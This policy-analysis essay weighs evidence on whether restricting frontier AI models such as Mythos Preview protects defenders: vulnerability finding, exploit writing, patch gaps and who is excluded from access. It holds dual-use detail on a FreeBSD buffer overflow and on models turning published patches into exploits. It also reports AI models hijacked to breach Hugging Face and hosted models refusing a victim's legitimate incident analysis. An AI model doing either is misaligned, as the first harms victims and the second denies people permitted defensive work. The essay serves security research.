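Results from the data-transfer program curl give this suspicion some support. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and, by Epoch's count, raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that the model's report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, very clearly and with hardly any mistakes. He saw no evidence that the model found deeper problems than earlier tools had. However,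 curl has been searched so thoroughly that little is left for any tool to find, so it is a poor test for comparing good tools.

Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, made a more useful comparison because it kept the harness the same and changed the model. Other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs and explained well why they mattered, but stopped without working out whether anyone could exploit them. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious exploit. Building exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges better which flaws are serious.

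### AISLE's test on FreeBSD

Cloudflare compared Mythos Preview with other large models, while AISLE used much smaller ones. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs software flaws with whichever model suits the task, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

It chose the flaw that Anthropic had used as a showcase, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system's network file-sharing code. A function copies a credential from an incoming message into a 128-byte block of memory, where a header already takes up 32 bytes and leaves 96. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long and the function never checks its length, so an attacker can write 304 bytes past the end of the block. This overwrites, among other things, the address of the code that the processor will run next, which can give a stranger on the network complete control of the machine.

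In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that all eight models tested detected this flaw. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort asked each model a single question and gave it no tools.

But Fort had cut the relevant function out of the kernel and told the models that the length came from a network packet, whereas Anthropic's model had found the function itself. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes this objection, and Fort largely concedes it. He calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search, though he adds that a good harness would also narrow the search before having a model assess the code.

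A reader named Chase Brower noticed another weakness in the result. A model that calls every function vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. When Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the repaired code through most of the models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model from the same family, correctly called the code safe every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time. Their usual mistake was to claim that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but the program stores the length as a type of number that cannot be negative.

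Small models did worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. The flaw involves arithmetic that wraps around when numbers get too large, and only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem. Qwen3 32B had given the FreeBSD flaw a perfect severity score, but its answer here was that the OpenBSD code was "robust to such scenarios".

### Searching a whole codebase

False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose, for illustration, that one file in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and that a model recognises every flaw but also flags 10% of the sound files. In 10,000 files it would report the 10 real flaws along with 999 false ones, so about 1% of its reports would be right. A model can therefore pass AISLE's first test and still be of little use to somebody who does not know where to look.

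Searching for a flaw also costs more than the run that finds it. Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost less than $50, but they could not have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the preselection had helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. None of them gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight attempts, but only after blaming something else. When Semgrep supplied only that function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and the Chinese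 model Qwen 3.6-plus found it in seven of eight attempts.

Semgrep's test confirms that AISLE had removed most of the difficulty. It does not show that open-weight models are much worse than frontier models, because frontier models also failed on whole files. However, Semgrep used almost no harness, and AISLE's main claim was about what a harness adds.

AISLE tested that claim later in April. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a three-stage scanner of about 1,700 lines. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, uses the briefing to look for flaws, and then reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence. The scanner examines every file rather than deciding where to look, and it does not run the code.

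Fort first gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. The scanner found the known flaw in two of three attempts with GPT-OSS-20b and in all three with GPT-OSS-120b. Neither model reported the flaw in the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b had made that mistake on the isolated function, and the repeated review apparently prevented it here.

He then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano. After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them, and its security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost less than $100 in model fees.

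This is good evidence that a small model can find new flaws in important software without being told where they are. The $100 does not include the cost of the specialists who built the scanner and checked its findings. Nobody knows how many of the hundreds of findings that AISLE did not examine were real flaws. Fort also acknowledges that the scanner would miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL.

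An independent repetition shows that the scanner's user still has to do much of the checking. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes running the scanner on about fifty FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. The blogger read all of them and found one real defect, which was not the flaw he was looking for. With GPT-OSS-20b, that flaw was among 47 uncertain findings, which the scanner discards.

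Both models did better when the test was repeated. Gemma detected the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived review in 11 of 14 attempts. False alarms were a more persistent problem, so the blogger added a stage in which the same model had to trace each suspected flaw back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In a separate test, the new stage kept the real flaw in all five attempts. He designed the stage knowing which flaw he wanted to keep, so it may work less well on unfamiliar code, but it improved the results without any change to the model.

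Larger models that anyone can use have found more serious flaws. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos reports that he reproduced some of Anthropic's findings and discovered new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, using a harness he wrote. AISLE says it and Anthropic each received credit for three security advisories in the same FreeBSD release cycle. In August 2026, the security company Wiz found a flaw in the programming language PHP that let a stranger take over websites running Drupal or WordPress. Willison (2026) reproduces the timeline, which lists Wiz's own tool, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting from the flaw to confirmed attacks on both systems took two days.

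All of these people were specialists. Their results show that a skilled attacker does not need a restricted model to find serious flaws, but they are little evidence of whether a beginner could do the same.

### From a flaw to an exploit

Small models are much further from replacing Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Fort asked several of them how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them that two common defences were missing: the kernel loads its code at predictable addresses, and it has no guard value after the affected block of memory to reveal an overflow. All of them suggested a suitable technique, stringing together fragments of code already in the kernel.

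Fort then gave the small models a harder problem. The instructions for the attack took up more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow had room for only 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by triggering the flaw fifteen times and delivering a piece of the attack each time. None of the small models proposed this, although several suggested shorter attacks or other places to store the instructions. Nobody tested these suggestions. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview is better at this sort of engineering, but he expects the gap to narrow once smaller models have tools.

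The FreeBSD exploit did not require Mythos Preview, however. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post by a critic of Anthropic, recounts that the security firm Calif asked Opus 4.6 to attack the flaw three days after FreeBSD had published it. Opus 4.6, which was generally available, produced two working exploits in about four hours. Yet the same model had almost always failed in Anthropic's Firefox test. The difference is probably due to the targets, since the FreeBSD kernel lacked defences that make most modern software harder to attack. The advantage an attacker gains from the restricted model therefore depends on how well the victim has protected its software.

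Small models can carry out simple attacks on websites. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) tested models that people can run on their own hardware against Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop used for training. The best results on single-step attacks reached 98.5%, but the models failed when an attack needed several steps in the right order.

Leading open-weight models do considerably better than small ones. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026* reports research by Tarun Koyalwar in which leading open-weight models performed almost as well as closed-weight models under identical conditions. He found that models often knew how an attack worked but failed to carry it out. Since GLM-5.3 came out in August, Mythos Preview has lost most of its advantage over the best open-weight model at this stage, though it still outperforms small models.

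### Nine planted flaws

Most studies so far report what a model and a harness achieved together. Riegler and colleagues tried to separate their contributions. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different kind, along with harmless code that looks dangerous. They searched it with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

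In the full pipeline, seven copies of the model, each with a different role, first read the source code. Fixed search patterns picked out suspicious lines, and another component corrected the model's labels for the flaws. The pipeline then ran the program on inputs the researchers had written by hand and on variations produced by the model, while AddressSanitizer, a standard debugging tool, checked for memory errors. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

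The researchers next tested the same model without the handwritten inputs, the search patterns and the label correction. It did not produce an input that crashed the program for any of the nine flaws. On the easier test of pointing to the faulty line, it succeeded for two, and it correctly named the type of flaw for only one of those. Some of its test inputs contained placeholder text, or the names of constants instead of their values.

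In the full pipeline, conventional search patterns and handwritten inputs found seven of the nine flaws. The model was credited with only one, a set of login details written into the code, and a simpler search had also found it.

Opponents of restriction can point out that, with the pipeline, a laptop found all nine flaws using a model far smaller than any a government would consider controlling. They can argue that controlling the model therefore misses most of what makes a system dangerous. Supporters can respond that the same model found none of the flaws without the pipeline, which took months of expert work to build. The researchers had also revised the pipeline five times against the same nine flaws, and one early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments.

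Riegler and colleagues accept much of the supporters' argument, including that the need for expertise holds back the typical attacker. But restrictions are mainly aimed at governments and organised criminals, who can build their own harnesses, and a harness becomes available to everyone once somebody publishes it. They conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient, and that whoever assembles the whole system should have to assess what it can do. They also see their own thesis as a reason for restriction, because a developer's tests show only what its own harness got out of the model. Somebody with a better harness may get more, so caution before release makes sense.

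Their reply is right about skilled groups but does not settle premise 1. A government that can build an excellent harness can put either an open-weight model or a restricted one in it. The uplift from the restricted model is the difference between what those two systems can do, and in Cloudflare's comparison the better model went further in the same harness. The experiment cannot measure this difference because it used one size of model throughout, as the researchers acknowledge. Publishing this pipeline also would not help attackers much, since it was built around nine known flaws in a toy program. AISLE's scanner, which is also public and works on real software, is a better example of the danger the researchers have in mind.

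### What a harness can supply

AgentFlow, a system that Liu, Shou and colleagues described in 2026, is the strongest evidence that a harness can make up for a weaker model. It designs the harness automatically by changing how several AI agents divide the work, testing the change, and using the results to propose the next one. The results include which parts of the target the agents reached and which memory errors they caused. According to Riegler and colleagues, AgentFlow used an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, including two critical ones that let an attacker escape the sandbox.

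AgentFlow's search used 192 graphics processors for seven days. At roughly $100 per processor per day, the price Interconnects assumed in April, that would cost about $134,000. A state or a successful ransomware gang could afford this, but most individual criminals could not. AgentFlow replaced access to a restricted model with computing power and research skill, which are also scarce.

A harness makes the most difference when a model can do every step of an attack but sometimes gets one wrong. Suppose a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time and has to stop at its first mistake. It will finish about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If the harness detects each failure and lets the model retry once, the chance of getting each step right rises to 99%, and the model will finish about 72% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so a retry usually helps less than this. If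 the model can never do one of the steps, it will not finish however many retries the harness allows.

A harness can repeat attempts and check the results, but it needs a reliable way to recognise success. Memory errors crash the program, which is partly why small models with good tooling are so good at finding them. Flaws in a program's logic may not cause a crash. An exploit is also easy to check, because it either gives the attacker control or doesn't, but somebody has to come up with the idea first, as with the fifteen-part attack on FreeBSD.

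Small models have shown the least success in long attacks, which combine both difficulties. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated company network, according to *That Mythos moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. When Epoch AI published its review, Mythos Preview was also the only model that had finished a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it completed in three of ten attempts.

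Premise 1 is therefore weak for finding flaws but fairly strong for exploiting well-defended software and carrying out long attacks, at least against attackers who have only small models. This supports Anthropic's choice to let its general model, Opus 5, search source code but block it from writing exploits. Withholding the whole model from the public would also deny people a search ability they can largely get elsewhere.

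The table sets out the published results by stage. "Small" covers models that a single computer can run, plus GPT-5.4-nano.

| Stage | Small models | Leading open-weight models | Restricted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a flaw in a selected function | Found the FreeBSD flaw every time, but several also reported it in the repaired code | Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 found the FreeBSD flaw but made the same mistake on the repaired code | Mythos Preview found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws without anyone selecting the function |
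| Searching a whole codebase | Found new bugs in the FreeBSD kernel, among many false alarms that people had to check | GLM 5.1 found new zero-days; AgentFlow's model found ten browser flaws with 192 processors | Mythos Preview found flaws decades old, with few false alarms; its lead over other frontier models is unclear |
| Writing an exploit | Single-step attacks on a training website; untested plans for FreeBSD | GLM-5.3 builds complete exploits; Kimi K3 completed none in 41 browser tasks | Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on Firefox without its sandbox, against twice for Opus 4.6 |
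| Running a long attack | Failed at multi-step attacks on a training website | Kimi K3 finished AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview finished it three times in ten |

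## What a lead of several months is worth to defenders

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview a little under five months after Project Glasswing began. Premise 4 of the case for restriction is that defenders use that time to remove flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July. But a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install a fix, and most of the delay comes after discovery.

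### From discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, a free encryption library. Mythos Preview found an error in it that would have let an attacker pass off a fake website as a bank's. The library's maintainers had patched the error by 22 May, when Anthropic described it in its first update on Glasswing.

After a model reports a possible flaw, someone has to triage it by reproducing it, judging how serious it is and checking whether a fix already exists. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do this for open-source software. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, about 17%, and Anthropic (2026) calls human review the "rate limiting step". Anthropic also hasn't yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

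The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. By convention, they publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, is adopting a stricter policy, according to Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*. It will publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028.

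The maintainers then have to write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing. Many are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Górny (2026), a packager for the Linux distribution Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that even after discarding the junk reports, projects have to decide how important each remaining report is and whether the fix that came with it is sound.

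A finished patch protects users only once it is in a version they can install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher who looks for "backport gaps", security fixes that developers have made in a project's main code but left out of its released versions. A fix to a library such as wolfSSL also needs a second round of releases, because each device maker has to put the new version into its own update.

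Installing the fix is the last step and can be the slowest. A browser updates itself, but the owner of a factory controller may have to stop production to install a fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, so its figures do not cover installation.

### A model of the lead

Suppose that open-weight models can find a flaw L months after a restricted model can. Defenders take d months to find the flaw and release a fix. F(t) is the share of systems whose owners have installed the fix t months after its release. When the open-weight model arrives, the share of systems still exposed is

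1 − F(L − d)

If d is longer than L, no fix exists yet and every system is exposed.

The table applies this to two kinds of product, using invented figures. In both cases, some owners never update. Of those who do, half install the fix within the stated time, half of the rest install it within the next period of the same length, and so on.

| | Automatically updated browser | Industrial equipment |
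|---|---|---|
| Time to find and fix (d) | 1 month | 3 months |
| Time for half of updating owners to install | 1 week | 12 months |
| Owners who never update | 2% | 20% |
| Exposed if L is 2 months | 7% | 100% |
| Exposed if L is 5 months | 2% | 91% |
| Exposed if L is 8 months | 2% | 80% |
| Exposed if L is 24 months | 2% | 44% |

A five-month lead is ample for the browser, and three more months would add nothing. It barely helps the equipment, and even a two-year lead would leave almost half of it exposed. Extending the lead from five months to seven would reduce the share of equipment exposed from 91% to about 83%, as would getting owners to install fixes twice as fast.

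The formula assumes that defenders find the flaw. If they find only a share p of the flaws that open-weight models will later be able to find, average exposure is 1 − pF(L − d). With p at one half, the browser's exposure after five months is 51% rather than 2%. So the browser's developers gain most by searching more thoroughly, and equipment owners by installing fixes sooner.

An exposed system may still be hard to attack. Anthropic advises network defenders to use measures that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs. These measures matter most for equipment that its owners can rarely update.

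### Why the lead can recur

The release of GLM-5.3 ended defenders' head start on the flaws that Mythos Preview could find. By then, selected defenders were using stronger models, which can find flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. If developers give each new generation of models to defenders first, and open-weight models stay L months behind, defenders get an L-month head start on each new batch of flaws.

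Firefox shows how many more flaws a new model can find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, then found and fixed 271 more while testing Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may come from a longer search, but the earlier model clearly missed many flaws.

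A recurring lead benefits new software most. A developer who checks a program before release can remove the flaws before anyone installs it, so it doesn't matter how quickly customers update.

Owners who update their systems slowly benefit least. Anthropic released four new Mythos models between April and November 2026. An owner who needs a year to install fixes would still be installing the first batch when the fourth model arrived. Defenders will also keep getting this lead only as long as developers keep restricting their best models, and a single competitor can end it early.

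### What Glasswing has produced

The partners' count of 129,000 flaws includes all those found, whether or not they have been fixed. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500, and reviewers have so far rated more than 33,000 of the combined total critical or high in severity. The partners' count comes from a survey that only some of them answered. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but that depends on what the other partners found.

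Evidence of repairs comes from individual partners, which own their code and employ people to repair it. Mozilla made 271 fixes. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs to open-source software have been much slower. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's figures for reports and patches as of 22 May, which can be compared with November's.

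| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers released about 100 patches a month over this period, while Anthropic sent them about 650 reports a month. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of those will be wrong. Maintainers will also decide that some real bugs aren't worth fixing.

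Many reports have still waited a long time. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Some of those early reports were probably mistaken, or duplicates that Anthropic has since removed. But for much of the open-source software in the programme, d seems longer than GLM-5.3's five-month lag.

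Anthropic's own estimate, given in May, seems far better: serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it excludes the flaws still unpatched and would make repair look faster than it is.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes. It reports only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair. As KIberblick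 notes, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest here, as does Anthropic.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck is therefore also wrong to read the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first.

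VulnCheck's argument about the quality of reports is stronger. Anthropic's figure of 94.2% valid findings covers only the candidates that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. In October Anthropic launched a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. This saves time in triage but moves the work to the maintainers. The curl project has published 34 such reports. It rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

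### How a fix can help attackers

Turning a published fix into an exploit during the patch gap used to take scarce expertise. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete exploits from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, without access to the source code. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models also built some exploits, but fewer.

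In October 2026 Epoch AI showed that an open-weight model could do this to a current browser. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla puts security fixes in Firefox's public source code before shipping them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, and it had to work out for itself which changes repaired security flaws.

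GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Victims could have had files stolen from their computers just by opening the attacker's web page. Ament and colleagues put the computing cost at about $1,000 per version. They allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards intervened, though the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise.

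An attacker starting from nothing would have to spend more than $1,000. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The published fixes were also not quite enough to attack the most recent versions, because the model needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed despite about $100,000 of computing, though Epoch thinks better prompts or a stronger model might succeed.

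Releasing a fix can therefore raise the risk for a while for owners who update slowly. Suppose attackers are ten times as likely to exploit a flaw once they can study the patch. An owner who installs the patch after a week has faced as much risk as in ten weeks before its release, and is better off from the tenth week onwards. An owner who takes a year has faced ten years' worth. Leaving the flaw unfixed isn't safe either, because attackers will be more likely to exploit it once open-weight models can find it without a patch to guide them. But finding more flaws makes people safer only if the updates reach them quickly.

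The lead also let defenders publish fixes at less risk while only restricted models were good at turning patches into exploits. Fixes that maintainers released in May had about three months to spread before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Maintainers who release fixes now don't get that time, at least against a model as strong as GLM-5.3.

Developers can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and by shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. Epoch doubts that this is fast enough, since its own attacks took less than two days. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart note in *The Epoch Brief* that patch gaps also exist in phone operating systems and router firmware, which rarely update as quickly as browsers.

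Secrecy is harder for open-source projects, which do most of their work in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from scattered public clues, which makes it less effective to keep a flaw quiet until a fix is ready. Some projects are handling more reports in public because they receive too many to handle privately. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public.

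### Disagreement over the lead

Anthropic considers the lead valuable. Fasano and colleagues argue that Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before malicious actors had similar models. Mozilla is the best example. It fixed its flaws within weeks and can send updates straight to its users, so in the model its d is short and its F rises fast.

Critics think slow repair wastes most of the lead. VulnCheck calls the ledger's figures "a staggering failure". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier observed of the May update that almost none of the flaws had patches, and he objected that Anthropic would not release the details. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that experts still saw remediation as the real bottleneck.

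Anthropic agreed in its May update that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. Slow repair reduces the value of a lead but doesn't eliminate it. At the recent pace, each extra month allows about 100 more patches to open-source software, plus whatever Glasswing's partners fix in their own products, which outsiders mostly can't see. Judging by the critics' figures, paying for triage and repair would probably now achieve more than another round of scanning. Anthropic has started to help with this through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers deal with bug reports.

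A third group wants many more defenders to have the tools. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the generally available Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, the number of repairs depends heavily on how many people can scan code they can also fix.

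People without access to restricted models also find important flaws. In June, VulnCheck noted that AISLE, the start-up that tested small models on FreeBSD, had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. KIberblick runs a small scanning project and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects and says 80% are now fixed.

This is good evidence for giving many defenders capable tools, but weaker evidence for releasing the restricted models, since all these repairs happened without them. A general release would also reduce L to zero, because attackers would have the model on the first day, before defenders had fixed anything. Admitting more verified defenders keeps some of the lead. Anthropic did this in October, arguing in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that defenders need access to the best tools. But each new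 member adds another way for access to leak, and if they all scan the same volunteer projects, the queue there will get longer.

### Data that would decide between the views

The most obvious gap is in installation records. For each important product, somebody would have to publish the share of systems running a fix one week, one month and six months after its release. With these figures, the model could produce estimates instead of illustrations. If half of all industrial equipment had fixes installed within a month, the lead would be worth far more than the table suggests.

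Glasswing's partners could publish the dates on which they found each flaw, fixed it and shipped the fix. Totals are not enough, because a company that made good use of the lead by fixing 1,000 flaws in April would report the same total as one that fixed 1,000 in October and mostly missed it.

Researchers could also test whether attackers would have found the same flaws. They could give GLM-5.3 the unpatched versions of the software and see how many of the flaws found through Glasswing it also finds, then repeat the test with a model that was publicly available before April. If the older model finds most of them, defenders did not need restricted access to find them. If only GLM-5.3 does, the lead gave defenders extra time. If neither does, attackers who rely on open-weight models could not yet find the flaws, and publishing the patches may have made some of them easier to find. The test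 would have to exclude flaws whose details were public before a model's training ended, since the model might remember them.

Records of exploitation are harder to interpret. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two, or 0.45%. It infers that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but timely patches could also explain the low number, and most of the flaws have been public for only a few months. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the flaws for several years and compare systems that were patched promptly with those that were not.

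## Defenders who are shut out, and exemptions for them

Most people who defend computers have never had access to a restricted model. Premise 5 of the case for restriction is that these defenders lose less from it than attackers do. Nobody has measured either loss, but several documented cases show what particular defenders lost by being excluded.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an automated intruder broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had been testing with reduced safeguards.

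After a breach, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that the models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

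Willison thought this incident was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defence. It is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a defender in an emergency, since Hugging Face was clearly a victim investigating its own systems. It is weaker evidence about how restrictions affect attackers, because this intruder ran inside OpenAI with its safeguards already reduced, and no rule about customers would have affected it. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have an open-weight model ready before an incident, which also keeps sensitive data inside the company.

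The harm was small because a good substitute existed, which connects premise 5 to premise 1. When an open-weight model can do the work, excluded defenders lose little from the restriction, but so do attackers. Some defenders can also use substitutes more easily than others. Hugging Face had the servers and staff to run a large model, and a reader commenting on the disclosure asked what a smaller company without them should do.

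Verified access would have helped only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand. Anthropic's lowest verified tier now permits incident response, but the company aims to decide on applications within two days, and this intrusion took only a weekend.

### Who loses under which restriction

Safeguards on public models mostly affect security professionals with ordinary accounts. Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. This leaves him with a model several months behind the newest ones.

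Identity checks are harder on independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, an applicant reports being refused after passing the identity check. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user reports losing approved access when a paid plan lapsed and being unable to regain it after paying again. Such posts come only from people with a complaint, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not give. But the company has admitted to one fault in its verification process. After correcting it, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited people to reapply without guaranteeing approval.

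Until October, most volunteers who maintain open-source software could not use Mythos to check what it had found in their code. OpenAI invites maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee eligibility or a timeline. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, described in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, works with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software. This may suit an overworked volunteer better than an account would, because it supplies labour as well as a model.

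Small firms that test other companies' security must meet Anthropic's requirements for exploit work, and a new firm may have to wait a year to qualify. Operators of industrial systems probably lose less from lacking an account, since their main difficulty is installing fixes, but they depend on suppliers and security firms that need good models. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the industrial-security firm Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restriction creates "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time".

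Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies that concentrate on restricting models may neglect patching and resilience, a risk that wider access would not remove. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the American cyber-defence agency CISA for 2027. Nothing suggests that the restrictions caused that proposal, though, and a government could fund both restrictions and defence. The think tank also accepts that a temporary limit on Mythos may have been right.

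### The letter against the June order

The export order of June 2026 shut out more defenders at once than any other restriction. Two days later, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories that evening, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported more than 100 by 16 June. One signatory was Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions for defenders.

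The signatories argued that the problem Amazon had found in Fable 5 also existed in other leading models, and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic's later tests supported the first claim. The second was truer of Mythos 5 than of Fable 5, because Fable 5 already passed risky security requests to the older Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. The signatories knew the work well, but several ran security companies, and their letter is better evidence of experts' fears than of how much security work stopped.

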